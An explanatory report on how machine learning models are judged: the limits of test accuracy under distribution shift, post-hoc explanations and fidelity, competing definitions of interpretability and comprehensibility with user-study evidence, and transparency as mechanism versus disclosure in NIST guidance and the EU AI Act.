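# Comprehensibility, transparency and trust in machine learning, and the limits of test accuracy as a proxy for trust

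## Models, test accuracy and the words used for understanding them

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs by fitting them to examples instead of writing their rules by hand. The fitted program, or model, takes a description of a case and returns a prediction, such as whether an email is spam, a borrower will repay a loan, or a patient is in danger. Developers usually judge a model by its test accuracy, the share of correct predictions it makes on labelled cases not used in training. Many researchers think that people need something besides correct predictions before they trust a model. These researchers call it comprehensibility, transparency, interpretability or explainability, among other names, but they do not agree on what the names mean.

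### What a test score establishes

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which newly admitted patients are at high risk of a serious complication within thirty days. It has the records of 3,000 past patients. Each record lists facts known on admission, such as age, blood pressure and blood test results, together with the outcome, which serves as the label. Supervised learning is machine learning from labelled cases like these. A learning algorithm adjusts numbers inside the model, called parameters, to search a large family of possible rules for one whose outputs agree with the known labels. The finished model is a classifier, which takes a new patient's admission facts and returns "high risk" or "low risk".

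A model's agreement with the past records is weak evidence that it will predict well, because a flexible enough model can memorise all 3,000 patients and still do badly on the next one. Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, describes the simplest remedy, the holdout method. The developers set aside a random part of the records, often a third, as a test set and train the model on the rest. They then compare the model's predictions for the patients in the test set with what happened to those patients. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

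Accuracy is then a matter of counting:

accuracy = (1/n) × Σ [ŷᵢ = yᵢ]

Here n is the number of test cases, yᵢ is the true label of case i, ŷᵢ is the predicted label, and the bracket equals 1 when the two labels match and 0 otherwise. A missed emergency and a false alarm each count as one error. If the hospital's classifier is right about 940 of its 1,000 test patients, its accuracy is 94%.

That figure is an estimate, because another thousand patients would have produced a slightly different count. The usual way to express the uncertainty, which Raschka sets out, treats each prediction as the toss of a weighted coin that comes up "correct" with some fixed probability. For a reasonably large test set this gives a 95% interval of

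accuracy ± 1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / n)

For 940 out of 1,000, the square root is about 0.0075 and the margin about 1.5 percentage points, so the interval runs from roughly 92.5% to 95.5%. If the hospital drew many test sets from the same population and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy. The interval narrows as the test set grows. With the same 94% test accuracy, it would run from about 89% to 99% for 100 patients and from 93.5% to 94.5% for 10,000.

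A test score is good evidence specifically of how often a model is right about cases that played no part in its training. Much of its appeal is that developers can compute it without knowing how the model works, and in the same way for a three-line rule as for a network with billions of parameters.

The evidence is this strong only if the developers use the test set once. If they train fifty versions of the classifier and report the best test score, part of that score is luck, and the interval above doesn't account for that. Something similar can happen across a whole field, because researchers often compete for years on a benchmark, a public test set used to rank models. Hardt reports critics' complaint that models come to fit the quirks of the benchmark, so their scores misrepresent what they can do.

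### The same-source assumption

The interval also depends on the assumption that future patients will come from the same source as the patients in the test set. This assumption is built into the mathematics. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) defines a supervised learning problem by starting with a probability distribution over pairs (x, y), where x describes a case and y is its label. Raschka adds the standard condition that all the examples are drawn independently from that distribution. The test score estimates the chance of an error only under that distribution.

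Random splitting almost guarantees that test cases resemble training cases, which is easily mistaken for evidence that the cases met in use will too. As Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, developers typically get their training and test cases by dividing a single collection at random. Any oddity in the collection therefore appears in both sets. A later magazine version of the paper gives the example of an image classifier trained on photographs in which the only orange objects are basketballs. The classifier learns to label everything orange as a basketball. It scores well on the held-out photographs, where the only orange objects are also basketballs, but it would mislabel an orange.

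Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained and tested on and the cases it meets in use. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026), in *dashi*, a paper on software for detecting such differences in health data, define it as a change in the joint distribution P(X, Y) of patient features and outcomes, and they separate three forms:

- In covariate shift the mix of patients P(X) changes, but patients with the same features face the same risk as before. The hospital might open a geriatric ward and start admitting older people.
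- In prior shift the outcome P(Y) becomes more or less common, while the patients who have it look the same as they always did. A complication that peaks every winter would do this.
- In concept shift the relation between features and outcome, P(Y | X), changes. A new treatment might make a once ominous blood result nearly harmless.

In all three cases the classifier keeps returning "high risk" and "low risk" with no sign that anything is wrong. Fernández-Narro and colleagues call this a silent failure.

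Shift is common in medicine. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a systematic review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology, 81% of which did worse on data from outside the setting where they were developed. About half would score lower on a second test by chance alone, so the size of the drops is more informative than the 81%. Nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, so a loss of 0.1 is a fifth of the range between them.

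Outside research studies, the cause of a model's failure can be hard to identify. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused alerts from a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because nurses reported receiving far too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* names distribution shift as a possible cause, but also notes that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when resources are short. More than a quarter of hospital patients in that first wave died or went to intensive care. The high number of alerts may therefore reflect more frequent errors or an unusually sick population.

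### Black boxes, post-hoc explanations and fidelity

A person who doubts that the 94% will carry over to next year's patients might want to look at how the classifier arrives at its answers, but often this is impossible. A black box is a model whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings are hidden from them or too complex to follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes functions that are too complicated for any human to comprehend from functions that are proprietary. The two problems need different remedies. If a hospital buys a secret points score from a vendor, its doctors could perhaps follow the score in a minute if the vendor published it, whereas publishing every parameter of a deep neural network would not help most doctors understand it. The glossary in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) treats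 opacity as relative to the person, so a model can be opaque to its developers, to experts in the subject or to lay users, in each case for a different reason.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's prediction, produced after training and usually with separate software. It need not describe how the model actually computes. It might be a sentence in plain language, a list of similar past patients, or a heat map showing which regions of an X-ray most affect the output. One popular method, local approximation, makes many slightly altered copies of one patient's record, runs the classifier on each, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula might show that age and blood pressure account for most of this patient's "high risk" label. The alternative is to build a model simple enough to read directly, but Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that nobody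 knows how to do this for many modern systems, including large language models. For those systems, post-hoc methods are often the only tools people have.

Such an explanation can misdescribe the model even when the model's prediction for the patient is correct. Fidelity, also called faithfulness, is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually does. When an explanation can itself make predictions, as a short list of rules can, researchers often measure its fidelity as the share of cases on which it agrees with the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes this usage. If the rules give the same answer as the hospital's classifier for 900 of 1,000 patients, their fidelity on this measure is 90%, whether or not those answers are correct.

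Agreement on outputs is a weak form of fidelity, though. Rudin gives the example of a model that uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Because race is correlated with both in the American data, an explanation that cites race could reproduce most of the model's predictions while misdescribing how the model makes them. An explanation can also help its users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is incorrect. People would soon do better with this system than without it, because the highlights would show them which answers were correct, but the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg use the word plausibility for how convincing an explanation is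 to people, and they insist on measuring it separately from fidelity.

Researchers disagree about how much fidelity an explanation needs. Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box always falls short, because a perfectly faithful one could replace the model. She also argues that a person who knows that a tenth of the explanations are wrong, but not which tenth, cannot rely on any of them. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that explanations lose information, but conclude that researchers should grade fidelity by degrees and ask whether it suffices for a given model, task or type of input. This position looks more workable, given how much people already do with approximations, but it requires someone to set the threshold, which Jacovi and Goldberg left as a challenge to the field.

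### Interpretability as an umbrella word

Interpretability is the general word for how far people can understand a model or its predictions, and it has no agreed definition. Lipton found in 2016 that researchers routinely called models interpretable without saying what they meant. His reading of the literature suggested that the term was ill-defined, rather than so widely agreed on that nobody had bothered to define it. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". Many writers have adopted this definition, although it leaves "understandable" undefined.

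The situation has not improved much since. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) starts from the premise that the community still has no agreed formal definition of interpretability. Moshkovitz and colleagues looked at 617 papers on explaining models from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 77% proposed a new method, while only 11% contained any formal definition of what explaining was supposed to achieve. They had a language model read the papers, checked 25 of its answers by hand, and agreed with 88% of them. With so small a sample, the interval formula above allows a true agreement rate as low as about 75%. The 11% is therefore approximate, but a fair amount of error would still leave it well below 77%.

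The existing definitions conflict. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, treat explainability as the broad notion and count a black box as explainable once it comes with a readable and faithful explanation. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, reserve explainability for a further step, in which scientists connect what a model has learned with existing knowledge of the subject. By their definitions, a readable and faithful summary of the hospital's classifier would make it interpretable, but the classifier would become explainable only when a doctor could relate the summary to medical knowledge. Of the 15 practitioners and researchers interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*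 (2025), 7 treated "interpretability" and "explainability" as interchangeable.

Writers use comprehensibility, transparency and trust in different senses, and Lipton alone distinguishes several kinds of transparency. In this report, comprehensibility is how well a given group of people can understand a model or an explanation of it. Transparency is how far people can inspect a model's workings, or the facts about how it was made and is used. Trust is a person's willingness to accept risk from a model because they believe it will do what they expect.

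The definition of trust does not mention understanding, and it is not obvious that it should. Lipton observed that if trust is only confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model should be trusted, and interpretability would serve no purpose. He thought trust involved more than that, because what a test measures can differ from what people want from a model in use. Others would answer that the hospital should run more tests, and that good scores on unseen cases are all a person needs to trust a model.

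## What comprehensibility means and how it has been measured

If people need to understand a model before they trust it, there has to be a way to test their understanding. Accuracy can be measured by counting correct predictions, but comprehensibility is much harder to measure. In the 1980s the AI researcher Donald Michie defined machine learning by both predictive accuracy and the comprehensibility of what the machine had learned. By the 1990s the usual definitions mentioned only accuracy. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) attribute this change to researchers having a ready measure of accuracy but none of comprehensibility.

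### Definitions from Michalski to Gleicher

In 1983, Ryszard Michalski proposed a comprehensibility postulate, under which programs that learn rules from examples should produce descriptions that resemble the way people represent knowledge. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, note that Michalski called the postulate "crucial", but that later researchers rarely did more to meet it than keep their models simple. If a hospital's algorithm learned the rule "patients over 75 with low blood pressure are at high risk", the rule would satisfy the postulate because a doctor could have written it. A table of ten thousand parameters would not satisfy it, and the postulate gives no way to score the cases in between.

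Michie's criteria of 1988 are easier to test. Muggleton and colleagues restate them as three levels:

- A program meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it receives more data.
- It meets the strong criterion if it also states what it has learned in symbols, such as written rules.
- It meets the ultra-strong criterion if it also teaches those rules to a person, who then does better than someone who has only studied the training data.

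Most modern machine learning meets only the weak criterion. A program that prints correct rules nobody can use meets the strong criterion but fails the ultra-strong one, which tests how well people perform after reading the rules.

Neural networks store what they learn as numerical parameters, so they do not meet the strong criterion. In the 1990s Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik tried to address this by extracting decision trees from trained networks. A decision tree is a flow chart of questions that ends in a prediction. An extracted tree is a post-hoc explanation of the network, so it can be easy to read and still have poor fidelity. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, observed that Craven's extraction research focused on making the results concise.

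In a 2014 position paper on comprehensible classifiers, Alex Freitas compared several types of model and criticised using model size as the only measure of comprehensibility. In his 2016 framework, Michael Gleicher asked who must understand what. In a hospital, for example, a developer looking for errors may need to understand the whole classifier, while a doctor needs to see why it flagged one patient, and the patient may only want to know which test result mattered. A comprehensibility score therefore means little without a stated audience and task.

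### Counting rules, nodes and weights

Researchers who want a quick score usually count the parts of the model, such as the rules in a rule set, the conditions in each rule, the nodes of a decision tree (its questions and end points), or the non-zero weights in a linear model. A linear model multiplies each fact about a patient by a weight and adds up the results, so a fact with a weight of zero does not affect the result. Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021) point out in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* that a reader has far less to consider in a linear model with a few non-zero weights than in one with hundreds.

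Some researchers treat size and comprehensibility as the same thing. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 2013 algorithm whose designers said it maximised comprehensibility by minimising the number of rules and conditions. Markus and colleagues include size in their definition of interpretability. They consider an explanation interpretable if it is both compact and clear, where clear means that it gives a single rationale that stays similar for similar cases.

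Size is a practical proxy because a computer can count rules without recruiting participants, and a short rule takes less effort to read than a long one of the same kind. Learning algorithms also need a bias towards simplicity to predict accurately, since without it they could memorise the hospital's past patients, with a separate rule for each. Fürnkranz and colleagues accept this argument, but deny that it shows what people find understandable. They mention a joke by the cartoonist Randall Munroe about driving directions that are very short but that almost nobody could follow, which are to take every left turn except onto prime-numbered highways and streets named after presidents.

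### Whether people prefer short rules

Pazzani and colleagues tested a different idea, that experts judge rules by whether the rules fit what they already know. They trained algorithms on records from an Alzheimer's disease registry to separate mildly impaired patients from normal ones. The records contained each patient's age, sex, education and answers on two standard tests of memory and orientation. Some of the learned rules were accurate but strange. One classed patients as normal if they had more than five years of education, did not know the date and could not name a nearby street, even though wrong answers on these tests are supposed to be signs of impairment.

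The researchers then changed the algorithm so that it could use a wrong answer only as evidence of impairment and a right answer only as evidence of normality. They added similar constraints for age and education. Before the change, each list of rules had contained 4.65 conditions on average, of which 2.13 went against medical expectations. The constraints ruled out such conditions without reducing accuracy, which was 90.7% with the constraints and 90.6% without them.

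Two neurologists then rated 32 lists of rules, half of them learned with the constraints, from 0 to 10 on how willing they would be to follow each list when screening patients. The correlations below show how strongly a neurologist's ratings were linked to a property of the list, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one.

| | Neurologist 1 | Neurologist 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating without constraints | 3.25 | 0.25 |
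| Mean rating with constraints | 5.56 | 2.38 |
| Correlation with violations of medical expectations | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Correlation with number of conditions | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Correlation with number of rules | 0.28 | 0.01 |

Neurologist 1 had worked on the project for about a year and knew its purpose. Neurologist 2 had no connection with it, yet this neurologist's ratings were more strongly linked to violations, which makes the result more credible than one from two raters would normally be. With 32 lists, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.35, so neither neurologist's ratings show a reliable link with size. However, the algorithm kept all the lists short, so size had little chance to affect the ratings. Fitting medical knowledge was not enough to earn high ratings from Neurologist 2, whose average for the improved rules was only 2.38 out of 10.

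Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish three qualities that get mixed together when people judge models. They call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases, more justifiable if it violates fewer constraints from the user's prior knowledge, and more plausible if the user is more likely to accept it. A rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones is easy to apply but not justifiable. The forecast that tomorrow will be about as warm as today is easy to apply and agrees with experience, but few people would accept it as an explanation of the weather.

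To find out whether shorter rules are more plausible, researchers paid crowdsourcing workers in the United States, Britain and Canada to compare pairs of machine-learned rules. Each pair contained a short rule and a long one that covered a similar number of cases. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible from its odour alone, while the long rule required a broad gill, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print. The workers chose the rule they found more plausible and said whether they preferred it strongly or weakly. The researchers picked topics in which ordinary people could understand the rules but could not reliably check them.

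Kendall's τ, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1, measured the link between rule length and preference. A positive value means people preferred the longer rule.

| Subject of the rules | Rule pairs | Judgements | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 |
| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 |
| Edible and poisonous mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |

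Only the values for cities and mushrooms were statistically significant, and both favoured longer rules. But the analysis treats every judgement as independent, and the 250 judgements about mushrooms concern just ten pairs. If workers distrusted smell as a sign that a mushroom is safe, a few pairs could account for much of the effect. The study is good evidence against a general preference for short rules, but weaker evidence that people prefer long ones.

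Part of the preference for longer rules may come from misreading the word "and". An invitation to "friends and colleagues" includes people who are either, so a worker might think that an extra condition makes a rule cover more cases, when the rule then covers the same number or fewer. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the comparison with a new group, who had to answer quiz questions that depended on the logical meaning of "and". τ fell from 0.20 to −0.03 for cities, but only from 0.37 to 0.28 for mushrooms. Some of the change may reflect who remained in the study, because the quiz failure rate rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms, and those who failed were excluded.

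In a further experiment, the researchers told workers how many films matched each rule's conditions and what percentage of those films the rule classified correctly. Workers tended to find the rule with the higher percentage more plausible (τ = 0.24, compared with 0.00 when the figures were hidden), but the number of films had no detectable effect. In one pair, a short rule classified 52% of 995 films correctly and a longer one 53% of 55 films. The interval formula for test accuracy gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points for the short rule and 13 for the longer one, so the one-point difference is too small to show that either rule is more accurate.

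Earlier studies reviewed by Fürnkranz and colleagues suggest that the effect of a model's length on comprehensibility depends on what the reader already knows. In 1993 Igor Kononenko found that medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short. They preferred a method that showed the weight of every attribute for or against the conclusion. In 2011 Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson asked 100 students to compare models on two subjects. The students found larger models more understandable for labour data, which they were expected to know well, and smaller models more understandable for contact lens fitting, which they were not expected to know well. A short model may help readers who are new to a subject but may seem incomplete to experts.

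### Testing what people can do with a model

Asking people which model they prefer does not reveal whether they understand it. Muggleton and colleagues took their measure from the comprehension tests that schools give to children, who read a passage and then answer questions about it. They define the comprehensibility of a program P for a group of people S as

C(S, P) = the mean accuracy with which people from S can use P to classify new cases, after studying P briefly and without seeing it again

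The new cases are sampled at random from the program's domain. The measure is therefore test accuracy with a person, instead of a computer, applying the program. It is closely related to Lipton's simulatability, a person's ability to work through a model's calculation. The definition specifies an audience and a task, both of which are needed to answer Gleicher's question. Under this definition, a model can be comprehensible and wrong, because people can apply a mistaken rule correctly.

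Their first experiment used logic programs, which are sets of if-then rules about relations. They analysed the answers of 78 cognitive science students who had taken at least one course in Prolog, a logic programming language. The students saw a family tree and a program that defined an unnamed relation, such as grandparent, and answered seven questions about who was related to whom in that way. The program appeared again alongside the first question, which made the conditions easier than the definition requires.

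The results help test whether a program's size is a good proxy for its comprehensibility. The longest program defined great-grandparent in eight rules. Some students saw a version that used a helper rule for "parent" to cut this to three, but the shorter version brought only a marginally significant improvement, in the condition where students had the least other help. The program for ancestor had just four rules but was recursive, defining an ancestor partly as a parent of an ancestor. Averaging the published group means gives about 6.2 correct answers out of 7 for great-grandparent and 4.2 for ancestor. Counting rules would have predicted higher scores for ancestor, although tiredness may explain some of the drop because everyone did that problem last.

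Students who could name the relation also did better. On the ancestor problem, the 32 who named it correctly averaged 5.75, compared with 3.08 for the 39 who gave a wrong name. This fits Michalski's idea that people understand a description by connecting it with knowledge they already have. Students who had worked out the answers may also have found the name easier to guess.

The second experiment tested Michie's ultra-strong criterion. The researchers disguised the grandparent relation as a fact about invented chemicals, so that students could not rely on what they knew about families. Of 43 students, 22 first tried to work out the rule from labelled examples, and only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on the test questions. They then saw the four rules that a learning program called Metagol had found, and their average rose to 5.24. Practice could explain some of this improvement,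 since they were taking a similar test for the second time. But the 21 students who received the rules without first trying to find them averaged 4.33, which practice cannot explain.

Muggleton and colleagues call this the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning. The effect is large, but the low starting score may exaggerate it. Five of the seven questions asked whether a relation held, so guessing at random on those alone would earn 2.5 points on average. The starting score of 1.76 suggests that some students declined to guess. The participants also knew Prolog, and the program they had to learn had only four rules. The experiment shows that people can learn a relation they failed to find themselves from machine-learned rules, but a deep neural network does not contain such rules.

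Performance tests can also reveal differences between formats that a count of rules would miss. Johan Huysmans and colleagues (2011) gave people problems to solve with decision trees, rules or decision tables, which are grids that list combinations of conditions and the answer for each. They recorded people's accuracy, response time and confidence in their answers. According to Muggleton and colleagues, people did significantly better with decision tables on all three measures and also voted them the easiest to use. Allahyari and Lavesson's students, who only gave opinions, rated trees as more understandable than rules. In a 2016 study by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, people described a class three times more accurately from independent rules than from a list in which each rule applied only if none of the rules above it did.

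In performance tests, however, people usually do better with smaller models. Huysmans and colleagues found that people answered less accurately, more slowly and with less confidence as models grew, although the link was weaker in some parts of the study. Rok Piltaver and colleagues found a clear relation in the same direction in a 2016 study of decision trees. Fürnkranz and colleagues reconcile these findings with their own by pointing out that the studies measured different things. People find a long rule harder to apply, but they may still find it more convincing. Size is therefore a reasonable rough proxy for how easily people can apply models of the same format, but it doesn't reliably predict whether people will accept them.

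### Whether an opaque model can be comprehensible

All these tests assume that people can see the model or a summary of it. Researchers disagree about whether a model whose workings stay hidden can be comprehensible. In a 2018 survey of methods for explaining black boxes, Riccardo Guidotti and colleagues use comprehensibility as a synonym for interpretability, which leaves no separate place for such a model. Derek Doran and colleagues (2017) divide systems into three kinds:

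- An opaque system hides how it gets from inputs to outputs.
- An interpretable system lets users see, study and understand how it maps inputs to outputs mathematically.
- A comprehensible system gives out symbols along with its answer, such as words or pictures, which help users relate the answer to the input. Its workings may remain opaque.

By these definitions, the hospital's classifier would be comprehensible if it returned "high risk" together with the words "low blood pressure, poor kidney function", even if nobody could follow its calculations. A linear model could be interpretable without being comprehensible if it gave no such words and its reader had to work out what the weights meant. Muggleton and colleagues are also wary of equating access to a model's mathematics with comprehension. They want what the system presents to be comprehensible without expert interpretation.

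Markus and colleagues consider Doran's distinction unnecessary in practice and treat comprehensibility and interpretability as one notion. In their view, hidden workings matter because they limit how accurately an explanation can describe the model, and fidelity already covers that. Using one notion is simpler, but it only works if someone measures fidelity. A doctor who reads "low blood pressure, poor kidney function" may understand the words and still be wrong about what drove the prediction. Doran's terms make explicit the difference between understanding a system's symbols and understanding its workings.

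In *What is Interpretable?*, Lahav, Mastronarde and van der Schaar (2018) divide interpretability into comprehensibility and trustworthiness because, they argue, a model that clinicians understand but refuse to use has little value. They also criticize researchers for assuming, without testing, that simple approximations such as linear models and decision trees are inherently interpretable. They overlook Huysmans and colleagues, who had tested decision trees on people seven years earlier, but their criticism holds for many methods for explaining black boxes, whose designers had never tested them on the intended users.

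### Explanations from language models

A language model can explain an answer in fluent prose, which is difficult to score by counting parts. Luo and colleagues, writing about language-processing systems, say that no common standard of understandability exists, since a medical professional can follow terms that a layperson cannot. They list three ways to rate an explanation. Two are to measure its size and to ask whether the features it mentions make sense to people. The third, the only one that checks what the reader has learned, is to test how well a person can predict the model's output from the explanation alone.

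Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, studies three forms of explanation: highlighted input words, free text, and chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps that a model writes out before its answer. Sun judges them by faithfulness, plausibility and utility. Plausibility here means that an explanation appears coherent and understandable to people, and utility means that it helps them achieve a goal, such as making more accurate decisions. Fürnkranz and colleagues instead use plausibility to mean that people accept an explanation. An explanation can be plausible in either sense without the reader having understood anything correctly.

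An explanation that highlights a model's most important words can be short and still be poor. In Sun's example, a model checks a claim against a piece of evidence, and the most important words might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". A reader can take in three words at a glance, but a list of separate words doesn't show that "Rodney" appears in both the claim and the evidence, which is part of what supports the claim. Some newer methods therefore highlight pairs or groups of words, which gives people more to read but also more of what they need to understand the answer.

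Utility is close to Michie's idea of judging a machine by how much better people perform with its help, but less demanding, because an explanation that helps someone check one claim need not teach them anything they can apply to the next one. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, return to the original aim of teaching. They use automated AI explanations to teach people strategies for active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to ask about next.

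## What transparency means

Whether the hospital's doctors can understand the classifier depends first on what the hospital or its vendor lets them see. Researchers, standards bodies and lawmakers all call this transparency, but they use the word for two things. Some mean openness of the mechanism, so that a person can see how the model turns a patient's record into "high risk". Others mean disclosure, where the developers state what data they used, what the model is for, how they tested it and where it tends to fail. A vendor could publish every parameter without describing the training data, or describe the data and tests frankly while keeping the parameters secret.

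### Lipton's three levels

Lipton uses "transparency" in the first sense and applies it to the whole model, its parts and the procedure that trains it.

He asks that the whole model be simulatable, meaning that a person could take a patient's data and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in a reasonable time. Decision trees show that this requirement could apply to the size of the model or to the work needed for one prediction. Suppose each prediction from the hospital's tree requires ten yes-or-no questions. Each level of questions doubles the number of possible paths, so a full tree has 1,023 questions and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 end points, or leaves. A doctor with one patient follows one path and makes 10 comparisons, which might take a minute. With 20 questions per prediction, the doctor makes only 20 comparisons, but the tree can have more than a million leaves.

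Lipton therefore distinguishes simulatability based on the model's total size from simulatability based on the computation needed for one prediction. Which matters depends on what the person wants to find out. A doctor who wants to know why the tree flagged a particular patient needs only that patient's path, while a safety officer checking whether the tree ever lowers its risk estimate because of poor kidney function has to examine every place where it tests kidney function.

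Decomposability, the second level, requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. A tree node that reads "diastolic blood pressure over 150" meets this requirement, while a model whose vendor has renamed the inputs "feature 1" to "feature 40" does not. The weights of a linear model appear to meet it too, since each one gives the strength of the association between a fact and the outcome. Lipton warns that these weights can change with the choice of inputs, and he gives the example of flu and vaccination. Suppose a clinic has these records of who caught flu:

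| | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Older patients | 16 of 80 (20%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Younger patients | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All patients | 17 of 100 (17%) | 14 of 100 (14%) |

A linear model whose only input is vaccination status will give vaccination a positive weight, as if the vaccine raised the risk. If the developers add age as an input, the weight turns negative. Both models summarise the same records correctly, but a reader who takes the weight as the vaccine's effect will draw opposite conclusions from them.

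Algorithmic transparency, the third level, concerns training. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a unique solution, even with data nobody has seen yet. This offers some reassurance to a hospital whose software retrains the model every month without human oversight. Lipton wrote in 2016 that deep learning offered no such guarantee, because its training methods worked well for reasons researchers did not understand. However, a guarantee about training is little help in judging what a model has learned, since a linear model may converge on the false rule that orange things are basketballs.

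### Linear models and small neural networks

Lipton argues that linear models have more algorithmic transparency than neural networks, but are not always more transparent at the other two levels. A linear model might have 5,000 engineered features, which are inputs that developers compute from the raw record, such as the steepest six-hour fall in blood pressure divided by the patient's age. One prediction would take 5,000 multiplications, and many of the inputs would mean nothing to a doctor. A neural network with ten raw inputs, five intermediate units and one output has 61 parameters and needs only 55 multiplications, so a person could work out a prediction by hand.

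Lipton makes this comparison because deep networks usually work from raw or lightly processed data, while linear models often need heavily engineered features to predict equally well. In an earlier study of clinical records, he and his colleagues found that linear models could approach the performance of neural networks only by giving up decomposability.

This argument refutes a claim about whole families of models, but it doesn't refute the case for a short linear model. With the same ten raw inputs, a linear model would have 11 parameters, compared with the network's 61, and its weights would be easier to interpret than the network's intermediate units. The most widely used networks also have billions of parameters, too many to simulate by hand in either of Lipton's versions.

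### Algorithm, code and run

Lipton's levels treat a model as a piece of mathematics, but a hospital uses software on a particular machine, where other things can go wrong. The philosopher Kathleen Creel covers these in a second classification. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three forms of transparency:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm as a whole.
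- Structural transparency is knowledge of how programmers have written that algorithm in code.
- Run transparency is knowledge of how the program ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data.

Suppose the hospital's ten-question tree is medically sound and every doctor has a copy. The code might still replace a missing blood pressure reading with zero, so that anyone without a reading looks close to death. Or one ward's equipment might send temperatures in Fahrenheit to a program written for Celsius. A doctor who checked the tree on paper would find neither error. A test on held-out patients might reveal the first if some had missing readings, but it would miss the second unless the test records came from that ward.

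Creel writes about science, where researchers need to distinguish real findings from artifacts produced by the computation itself. Creel recommends that scientists seek whichever form of transparency is most useful for the task, and rejects some philosophers' advice to treat opaque systems as mere instruments. The recommendation seems sensible for the hospital too, since someone looking for the Fahrenheit error needs a log of that ward's inputs more than a better explanation of the algorithm.

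### Disclosure and model documentation

Developers usually disclose information about a dataset or model in a document. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, which record where a dataset came from and what it contains. A year later Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short reports that accompany a model and describe its intended uses, training and test data, and test results for different groups of people. A card for the hospital's classifier might record that the developers trained it on 2,000 adult admissions at one hospital, that it correctly classified 94% of 1,000 others, and that nobody has tested it on children.

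Such a card doesn't describe how the classifier computes, but it can be more useful than the parameters. A doctor at a children's hospital would learn at once that the 94% doesn't apply there, which would be very hard to work out from a list of weights. But the card only helps if it is true and complete, and its readers usually can't check whether it is.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also treats transparency as disclosure. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it. The framework has two separate terms for understanding the system. Explainability refers to a representation of the mechanisms behind the system's operation, and interpretability refers to the meaning of its output in the context of its intended purpose.

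If the classifier flags a patient, a log of the time, inputs and software version would provide transparency in NIST's sense. An account of how low blood pressure and poor kidney function raised the score would provide explainability. For interpretability, the doctor would need to know what "high risk" means, for example that three in ten such patients develop the complication within thirty days. NIST's explainability is close to Lipton's transparency, so a vendor and a buyer could agree on a "transparent" model and expect quite different things.

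### Transparency in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, creates several transparency duties but does not formally define transparency. The closest it comes is Recital 27 of its explanatory preamble, quoted in the legal commentary *Transparency Obligations*. The recital includes traceability and explainability, but much of what it describes is disclosure: making people aware that they are dealing with an AI system, informing deployers (the organisations that use it) of its capabilities and limits, and informing affected people of their rights.

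Article 13 is the main provision for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 13* text, as amended to July 2026, requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", which is close to what NIST calls interpretability. The provider must also supply instructions that deployers can understand. These must state the level of accuracy the provider has tested and any known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect it, so a test score alone is not enough. Information that helps explain the output is compulsory only "where applicable", so a provider might satisfy much of Article 13 without revealing how the system produces its output.

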